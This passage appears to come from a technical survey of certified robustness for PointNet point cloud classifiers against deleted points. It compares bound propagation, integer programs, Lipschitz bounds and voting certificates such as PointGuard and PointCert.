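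*Learning to Sample* reports that PointNet loses little accuracy when the whole critical set is deleted, which gives some reason for optimism. The deletion lowers every untied pooled value at least as far as the lower corner for t = 1, so the network probably still predicts the right class at that corner for most clouds. But a certificate has to cover the entire box, including places where the features that support the predicted class have fallen and those that support a rival have not.

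Interval propagation also loosens the bound because it treats the hidden units as independent. In the two-unit head, raising u₂ lowers the input of the first unit and raises that of the second by the same amount. Inside the box for t = 1, the margin is therefore exactly u₁ + u₃ − 1.25, which is at least 0.15. Interval propagation gave a lower bound of only 0.05 because it used the highest u₂ for one unit and the lowest for the other.

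Linear bound propagation reduces this second kind of looseness by bounding each unit above and below with linear functions of the inputs instead of constants. In the two-unit example, it gives the correct minimum over the box, 0.15.

### Assigning each loss to a deleted point

A linear bound also makes it possible to use the fact that a pooled value falls only if the point that holds it is deleted. Suppose that the margin is at least A·u + B everywhere in the box, where A has one coefficient for each feature. For each critical point i, define

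w_i = Σ_j max(A_j, 0) · (u_j(S) − h_j^(t+1)(S)), summed over the features j that point i holds.

This is the largest loss that can come from the features that point i holds. An adversary with budget t can delete at most t of the critical points, so after any such deletion

margin ≥ A·u(S) + B − (the sum of the t largest w_i).

Features with negative coefficients don't appear in w_i because lowering them can only raise this bound. Computing the bound requires sorting the w_i but not searching over sets of points.

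The table compares the lower limits on the margin in the two examples.

| Method | Linear head, t = 1 | Linear head, t = 2 | Two-unit head, t = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval propagation | −0.05 | −1.05 | 0.05 |
| Exact minimum over the box | −0.05 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| Losses assigned to points | 0.15 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exact minimum over deletions | 0.15 | −0.45 | 0.25 |

For t = 1, the new bound is exact in both examples and certifies the linear head, which the box could not. For t = 2, it is still too pessimistic because it allows features 1 and 3 to both fall to 0.3. Feature 1 falls that far only if a and b are deleted, and feature 3 only if b and d are deleted, so both falls together would need three deletions.

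### An exact integer program

An integer program can remove the remaining looseness. It minimises the margin over all deletions, using variables that record which points are gone.

1. For each point i, the variable d_i is 1 if the point is deleted and 0 if it is not. The d_i add up to at most t.
2. For each feature j, rank the points by their values and keep the first t + 1. The variable s_jr is 1 if the point at rank r supplies the pooled value, and the s_jr of each feature add up to 1.
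3. Require s_jr ≤ 1 − d_i for the point i at rank r, and s_jr ≤ d_i for every point i ranked above it. The pooled value then has to come from the highest-ranked survivor.
4. Set u_j = Σ_r s_jr · h_j^(r)(S).
5. Add the head's linear layers as equations. Each ReLU unit needs another 0-or-1 variable to record whether it is active, unless interval propagation has already settled this.
6. Minimise the margin against each rival class.

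If every minimum is positive, the cloud has a certificate. If one is negative, the d_i identify a successful attack.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) describes exact verification with integer programs as too complex for point cloud networks. But it studies points that move, so an exact program would have to include the point function h for every point. With 1,344 hidden units per point, a cloud of 1,024 points would need about 1.4 million ReLU units. When points are only deleted, all point features are known constants, so the only hidden units in the program are the 768 in the head. For t = 10 the program also has 11,264 ranking variables, but these don't have to be restricted to 0 or 1, because the d_i determine them.

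The program may still take exponential time in the worst case, as the hardness proof in the previous section suggests. Gowal and colleagues stopped a commercial solver after ten minutes per image when verifying image classifiers. With the same time limit per cloud, the 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40 would take up to about 17 days on one machine. Stopping early can still produce a certificate, because the solver maintains a lower bound on the minimum as it runs, and a positive bound is enough.

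### A bound from the distances between points

The box uses the values that the network computed for a particular cloud. Another bound uses only the positions of the points and how quickly the features can change in space. A feature h_j is L-Lipschitz if

|h_j(x) − h_j(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all positions x and y.

Suppose an adversary deletes the point x that attains the maximum of feature j, and the nearest surviving point y is at distance δ. The pooled value is then at least h_j(y), so it falls by at most Lδ. If the adversary deletes a set D of points, no pooled value falls by more than L times the largest distance from a deleted point to its nearest survivor.

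This largest distance is the Hausdorff distance between S and S∖D. The Hausdorff distance between two clouds is the largest distance from any point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. It doesn't require the clouds to have the same number of points, so it suits deletion.

*On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Skianis, 2025) proves a general version of this bound. Max pooling of K features is Lipschitz in the Hausdorff distance with constant √K. A max-pooling network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √K · Lip(h) · Lip(γ), where Lip(h) and Lip(γ) are the Lipschitz constants of the point function and the head. Average and sum pooling are not Lipschitz in this distance. For example, adding a thousand copies of an existing point leaves the Hausdorff distance at zero but can change the average substantially.

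With 1,024 features, √K is 32. For deletions this factor can be smaller, because each changed feature belongs to one of at most t deleted points. For a single deleted point x with nearest survivor y, the falls in all of its features together are no longer, as a vector, than h(x) − h(y). Adding the squared lengths for all deleted points gives

‖u(S) − u(S∖D)‖ ≤ √t · Lip(h) · d_H(S, S∖D),

where d_H is the Hausdorff distance. For t = 10, this replaces the factor 32 with about 3.2.

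The difference between two class scores changes by at most √2 · Lip(γ) times the change in the pooled feature. The prediction is therefore safe against t deletions if its margin exceeds

√2 · √t · Lip(γ) · Lip(h) · δ_t,

where δ_t is the largest Hausdorff distance that t deletions can cause. To find δ_t, compute the distance from each point to its tth-nearest neighbour and take the largest of these distances. An adversary reaches it by deleting a point together with its t − 1 nearest neighbours.

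This bound is weak for clustered deletions, which the attacks described earlier tend to produce. If 1,024 points cover a unit sphere evenly, the tth-nearest neighbour is roughly 2√(t/1,024) away. The last column of the table gives the margin needed for a certificate if Lip(γ) · Lip(h) were only 1.

| Deleted points | Distance to a survivor if scattered | Distance to a survivor if clustered | Margin needed |
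| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 4.4 |

Trained networks may have much larger constants. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so the usual approach is to multiply the layers' constants. If each of the eight layers in the basic PointNet had a constant of 2, the product would be 256. The required margin would then be about 23 for one deletion and 226 for ten.

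The Lipschitz bound is never tighter than the box for any single feature, because the box gives the exact largest fall in that feature. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the box will be narrow when the cloud is dense and the features change slowly.

### Verifiers for moved points

Several published verifiers handle PointNet, but they certify predictions against moved points, not deleted ones. Lorenz and colleagues' 3DCertify computes bounds that contain every cloud a transformation such as rotation can produce, then propagates them through the whole network. On clouds of 64 points, it certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects against every rotation of up to 60 degrees in either direction around the vertical axis. The experiment used 100 random test objects from ModelNet40 and a PointNet without T-Nets.

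Lorenz and colleagues also let every point move independently by up to 0.01 in each coordinate. In this test, the training made a very large difference to a max-pooling PointNet with 64 points per cloud.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct predictions with a certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| With interval bounds | 77.6% | 91.4% |

The result for ordinary training suggests that a deletion box might also fail on an ordinary PointNet. The comparison is imperfect because intervals for moved points widen through all eight layers, while those for deletion pass through only three. Training with interval bounds could probably help with deletion too. Gowal and colleagues add a loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow and slowly increase the perturbation from zero. Training for deletion could raise t from 0 in the same way. In Lorenz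 and colleagues' experiment, however, this kind of training reduced accuracy by 8 percentage points.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) developed 3DVerifier, which is faster than 3DCertify and can also handle T-Nets. For a nine-layer PointNet without T-Nets and clouds of 64 points, it certified shifts of 0.0051 per coordinate on average, compared with 0.0036 for 3DCertify. Each step of its search for the largest safe shift took 8.3 seconds instead of 51.4. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced MaxLin in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, mainly for image classifiers. It tightens the bounds on max pooling and also works with PointNet.

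### What their max-pooling bounds can contribute

Because point i may move, these verifiers bound the value x_i that it supplies for a feature between l_i and u_i. DeepPoly, the general verifier that 3DCertify builds on, uses the x_i with the largest l_i as a lower bound on the maximum and the largest u_i as an upper bound.

3DCertify and MaxLin improve on DeepPoly's upper bound. If x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1, DeepPoly bounds their maximum above by 1. Both newer methods give 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which is lower whenever x₂ is less than 1. 3DCertify finds this bound by constructing a convex shape for groups of up to ten values, while MaxLin calculates it directly from the two largest upper limits and one lower limit.

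The upper bound printed in Mu and colleagues' paper appears to be wrong. The paper gives the x_i with the largest upper limit as an upper bound on the maximum. Suppose that x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.9. If their actual values are 0 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9, but the printed bound is 0. The largest upper limit, 1, would be a correct bound, and the program may use that instead.

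None of the three verifiers certifies robustness to deletion as published, because each assumes that all n points are present. Their upper bounds on the maximum remain valid after deletion, since removing a point never raises the maximum. DeepPoly's lower bound can fail, because an adversary may delete the point it relies on. If the adversary deletes at most t points, the (t+1)th-largest lower limit l_i is a valid replacement, because at least one of the t + 1 points with the largest lower limits must survive. Combining this lower bound with the existing upper bounds would also cover an adversary who deletes up to t points and moves the others slightly.

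A certificate for moved points can also cover some deletions, because moving a point exactly onto a remaining point has the same effect as deleting it. A certificate for shifts of up to ε therefore covers every deletion in which each deleted point has a remaining point within ε. But 3DVerifier certified shifts of only 0.0135 on average for a five-layer PointNet without T-Nets and clouds of 1,024 points. Neighbouring points on the evenly covered sphere are about 0.06 apart, so the certified shifts are usually too small to cover even one deletion.

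Mu and colleagues report a much larger average certified shift, 0.374, for a nine-layer network with T-Nets. On the same sphere, a shift of that size would cover about 35 clustered deletions. But the smallest certified shift in that experiment was 0.001, and the doubt about the printed bound applies here too, so the average needs an independent check before anyone uses it for deletion.

T-Nets also complicate the order-statistic box, because an uncertain matrix turns the features of every surviving point into intervals. The first T-Net is manageable. It acts on the original coordinates, which are known, so the aligned coordinates depend linearly on the uncertain matrix. At the second T-Net, both the matrix and the features it multiplies are uncertain. 3DVerifier's linear bounds on products of two uncertain numbers could be used there, but the resulting intervals may be too wide to certify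 much.

None of the works discussed in this section builds a deletion certificate for point clouds from ranked feature values or critical sets, though other published work may.

### Certificates for deleted words

The closest published counterpart is in language processing. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) used interval bounds to verify a model's robustness to deleted words. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

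Welbl and colleagues compute the model's internal values for each possible single-word deletion, take the smallest and largest result for each value, and propagate these intervals through the remaining layers. They also extend the method to any number of deleted words. For max pooling and t = 1, the single-deletion procedure gives the order-statistic box if the intact cloud is also included.

They wanted to prove that the model never becomes more confident when words are missing, since high confidence without the relevant words suggests that it relies on superficial cues. A model with this property could still change its answer after a deletion, so the property is not a deletion certificate, and their verified accuracy can't predict how many point clouds a deletion box would certify. Their results do show how training affects the looseness of the intervals.

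On the SNLI collection of sentence pairs, ordinary training gave 77.2% accuracy, but only 2.8% of the examples were both classified correctly and verified. Training with interval bounds raised this share to 18.4% and lowered accuracy to 75.5%. For sentences of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could also check every possible deletion and so measure the true share of examples that stayed correctly classified.

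| Training | Verified with intervals | True share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Adversarial, using a search for harmful deletions | 5.1% | 31.9% |
| With interval bounds | 19.3% | 20.7% |

The adversarially trained model was the most robust of the three on these short sentences, but the intervals could verify only about a sixth of its robust predictions. Loose intervals could likewise lower the certified accuracy of a point cloud network. For small budgets, exact search could measure by how much.

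Verifying 300 examples with the intervals took 3 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary predictions. Checking deletions separately took almost 13 hours, even with the search limited to 200,000 runs per example.

Other work on text, such as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), has used interval bounds for replaced words, which are more like moved points than deleted ones. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) argues that interval bounds cannot handle insertions and deletions, because these change the length of the input. This is an obstacle if the intervals start at the input. Welbl and colleagues avoid it by computing the effect of deletion first and forming the intervals further inside the model. This is easy in PointNet, because the pooled feature has 1,024 values regardless of how many points remain.

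Several later methods certify text against deletion by randomly altering the input many times and combining the predictions. *Text-CRS* (2023) deletes words at random and calculates how many further deletions the combined prediction can withstand. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues showed that random deletion can also protect against inserted and replaced items. Their method gave a malware detector 91% certified accuracy against changes of up to 128 bytes. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach by adjusting the deletion rate to each input, since a fixed rate works poorly when inputs vary in length. Like the voting certificates for point clouds, these guarantees don't cover a single run of the original network.

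## Guarantees from voting over small subsets of the points

Bounds on the pooled feature apply to the network itself, but they may be too loose to certify many deletions. PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, instead draws many small random subsets of a cloud, classifies each one with the network (the base classifier), and predicts the class with the most votes. Deleting a few points can't affect subsets that never contained them. The proof doesn't use critical sets, so it holds for any base classifier.

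### From deleted points to lost votes

Suppose that each subset contains k of the cloud's n points, drawn uniformly without replacement, and that an adversary deletes t points. There are C(n, k) possible subsets, and C(n − t, k) of them contain only surviving points. The probability that a random subset contains none of the deleted points is therefore

q_t = C(n − t, k) / C(n, k) ≈ (1 − t/n)^k.

Liu and colleagues used clouds of 2,048 points and subsets of 16. For 50 deletions, q_t is the product of 16 factors, from 1,998/2,048 down to 1,983/2,033. This equals 0.672, so about a third of the subsets contain a deleted point. With subsets of 256 points, q_t would be 0.001, and almost all subsets would contain a deleted point.

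Let p_y be the share of all possible subsets that the base classifier assigns to the winning class y, and p_e the share it assigns to the runner-up class. The guarantee follows in four steps.

1. After the deletion, the possible subsets are exactly the old ones without a deleted point. They are a fraction q_t of the original total, and each still gets the same vote.
2. In the worst case, every lost subset had voted for y. The votes left for y are then p_y − (1 − q_t) of the original total.
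3. The runner-up keeps at most all of its votes, p_e.
4. The winner therefore stays the same if p_y − p_e > 1 − q_t.

For example, suppose 80% of the subsets vote for "chair" and 20% for "table", a vote gap of 0.60. Deleting 50 points removes 32.8% of the subsets. Even if all of the removed subsets had voted for "chair", "chair" would still have 47.2% of the original votes and "table" 20%, so "chair" would win with about 70% of the remaining votes.

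The certified budget is the largest t for which 1 − q_t is smaller than the vote gap. A gap of 0.60 gives a budget of 113 deletions with subsets of 16 points, but only 28 with subsets of 64 and 6 with subsets of 256.

A cloud of 2,048 points has about 4 × 10³⁹ subsets of 16, too many to count every vote. Liu and colleagues instead drew 10,000 subsets and used them to compute a lower limit for p_y and an upper limit for p_e, which replace the true shares. The probability that both limits hold is at least 99.99%. If the two limits overlap, the method abstains. The printed formula for the upper limit differs from the standard one by one vote, which makes little difference with 10,000 votes.

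Liu and colleagues also proved that p_y and p_e alone are not enough to certify a larger budget. For any larger t, there is a base classifier with the same shares whose vote changes or ties. In the deletion case, this classifier votes for y on every subset that contains a deleted point, as step 2 assumes. A real network is unlikely to distribute its votes this unfavorably, so the vote may withstand more deletions than the certificate guarantees.

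### Disjoint groups

PointCert, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gets a deterministic guarantee by dividing the cloud into m groups that share no points. It assigns each point to a group using a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same coordinates. Deleting a point therefore leaves the other points in their groups and can change only one group's vote. One changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so a lead of G votes certifies G/2 deletions, rounded down. If a tie would go to the rival, G is first reduced by one.

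With 400 groups, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 200 deletions. With PointGuard's settings, a unanimous sample of 10,000 votes certifies about 630.

The hash function needs to spread the points evenly across the groups, because the base classifier is more likely to misclassify a group with very few points. Zhang and colleagues obtained higher certified accuracy with MD5, a cryptographic hash function, than with a simpler rule based on the average of a point's coordinates, which produced less even groups.

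### Certified accuracy under deletion

Both papers report results on ModelNet40 with PointNet as the base classifier.

| | PointGuard | PointCert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points per cloud | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Subsets that vote | 10,000 random subsets of 16 points | 400 disjoint groups of about 25 points |
| Certified accuracy | 73.4% at 50 deletions, 64.3% at 100, 53.5% at 150 | 79% at 100 deletions |
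| Deleted share of the cloud | 2.4%, 4.9%, 7.3% | 1% |
| Guarantee | Error probability of at most 0.0001 per cloud | Deterministic |

Zhang and colleagues report the 79% certified accuracy for an attacker who may add, delete or modify 50 points. Modifying a point can change two groups, so this certificate requires a lead of 200 votes. A certificate against 100 deletions requires the same lead, so its certified accuracy is also 79%.

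The table doesn't show which method is better, because the clouds differ in size. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods directly on clouds of 10,000 points, and PointGuard certified no clouds against 50 arbitrary changes. But this result is weak evidence about deletion. To match PointCert's accuracy on intact clouds, they gave PointGuard subsets of 256 points, and 73% of such subsets contain at least one of the 50 points. A certificate against modified points requires a vote gap of more than twice that share, which is impossible because the gap can't exceed 1. A certificate against deletions requires a gap of 0.73, which a nearly unanimous vote can reach. PointCert still had the higher certified accuracy under deletion in their comparison.

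Under actual deletion attacks, the order reversed, and PointGuard kept more accuracy than PointCert when thousands of points were missing, because its subsets were still full size while PointCert's groups had shrunk. For these attacks, Zhang and colleagues adapted Wicker and Kwiatkowska's method to voting by finding the critical points of each subset and deleting the points that were critical in the most subsets.

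### How tolerance of random deletion becomes a guarantee

Drawing k points at random is the same as deleting the other n − k at random, so the share p_y is the probability that the base classifier predicts y after random deletion. PointGuard's subsets of 16 correspond to deleting more than 99% of the cloud. PointNet's accuracy in random deletion tests therefore leads directly to a worst-case guarantee for the vote, even though it is a poor guide to the worst case for a single run.

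Let A be the base classifier's average accuracy on random subsets of k points from the test clouds. A cloud has a correct prediction and a certificate whenever fewer than q_t/2 of its subsets get a wrong vote, since the vote gap is then larger than 1 − q_t. The average share of wrong votes is 1 − A, so at most 2(1 − A)/q_t of the clouds can reach q_t/2. Apart from sampling error in the vote count,

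certified accuracy at t ≥ 1 − 2(1 − A)/q_t.

Meyer and Reitmann's ordinary PointNet, trained on full clouds of 1,024 points, was 87.9% accurate when given 128 points. If those points were drawn at random, voting over such subsets would have a certified accuracy of at least 53% against any five deletions, without retraining. Their separate PointNet trained on 16 points was 83.0% accurate. If its points were also drawn at random, voting with it would have a certified accuracy of at least 49% against 25 deletions, the same share of the cloud as 50 out of 2,048. Both certified accuracies are lower bounds, and the true values could be much higher if most of the wrong votes come from a few difficult clouds.

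The base classifier's accuracy on the subsets, A, also limits certified accuracy. A certified cloud needs p_y to exceed 1 − q_t, so certified accuracy is below A/(1 − q_t). The PointNet trained on full clouds was only 18.7% accurate with 16 points, so a vote over subsets of that size could certify at most 26% of clouds against 75 deletions. Training the base classifier on small subsets is therefore important, and Liu and colleagues found that it increased certified accuracy substantially.

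Zhang and colleagues likewise got their best results by training the classifier on the small groups. For customers who can't retrain the classifier, they added a second network that fills in the missing parts of each group before it goes to an ordinary classifier. This gave higher certified accuracy than the ordinary classifier alone, but lower than training on groups.

Max pooling affects the guarantee only through the base classifier's accuracy on small subsets. Another network can be a better base classifier if it is more accurate on 16 random points, even if every point affects its output. The base classifier may also contain T-Nets or normalise each subset separately, because the proof only requires each vote to depend solely on its own subset. Normalising the whole cloud after a deletion breaks this condition, and for PointCert it would also change the hash values and move points into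 different groups.

The certificates apply to the vote, not to a single PointNet run on the full cloud. The vote runs the network only on subsets of at most k points, so changing the network's output on larger clouds would not affect any certificate.

### Combining voting with exact search

Both papers prove that their budgets are the largest possible if nothing is known about the base classifier, and Liu and colleagues suggest using information about the classifier in future work. The exact search over deletions described earlier is one way to do this with PointCert's groups.

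PointCert assumes that one deletion is enough to change a group's vote. Each group has only 25 points, so a program can test this by deleting each point in turn. Suppose the winner leads by 300 votes and wins ties. The ordinary certificate covers 150 deletions, because the adversary must change 151 votes to alter the result. If every group's vote survived the deletion of any one point, each changed vote would take at least two deletions, and the certificate would cover 301. If only some groups passed the test, the adversary would attack the others first, and the certificate would cover between 150 and 301 deletions.

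The test requires about 10,000 extra runs of the head for a cloud of 10,000 points. For a basic PointNet, these take roughly five times the computation of one ordinary run, because the point features can be reused. Neither paper tries this, so it is unknown how many groups would pass. Each group has far fewer points than the network has features, so most of its points may be critical. The test would then help only if margins are large enough that a change in the pooled feature does not change the prediction.

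### The price of voting

Voting lowers accuracy on intact clouds because each vote uses only a few points. Liu and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy than with an undefended PointNet. Smaller subsets lower this accuracy further, but certified accuracy then declines more slowly as more points are deleted. Using more groups in PointCert has the same two effects.

PointGuard also takes more computation. With the layer sizes of the basic PointNet, classifying 10,000 subsets of 16 points takes about 100 times as many operations as one run on 2,048 points. Computing each point's features once and reusing them would reduce this to about 23 times, but that doesn't work with T-Nets or if each subset is normalised separately. PointCert processes each point once and repeats only the head, so it needs about a fifth more operations than a single run. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes less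 than 0.51 seconds per cloud.

Random sampling creates two problems that PointCert does not have. First, there is a small probability that a certificate is wrong, at most 0.0001 per cloud in PointGuard. Second, the prediction depends on the sample. In the example with a vote gap of 0.60, the gap after 113 deletions could be as small as 0.005. With 10,000 votes, the typical sampling error in the gap is about 0.01, so the majority vote on the attacked cloud could be wrong even though the certificate is correct.

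### Voting certificates since 2023

No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to have improved on these deletion guarantees. A July 2026 paper by Li and colleagues still cites PointGuard as its example of certified robustness for point clouds.

The closest newer method, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025), certifies robustness to small shifts of points. It connects each point to its nearest neighbours, uses the resulting graph to choose 32 overlapping subsets of 128 points, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on them. The certificate assumes that the number of points stays the same. Deleting one point can change the graph and therefore many of the subsets, so the proof doesn't extend to deletion. Zhou and colleagues describe PointGuard and PointCert as the methods for added and deleted points.

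Methods for other kinds of data also use disjoint groups. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a hash function to assign each connection in a training graph to exactly one of several smaller graphs. An altered connection can then affect only a limited number of the classifiers trained on these smaller graphs.
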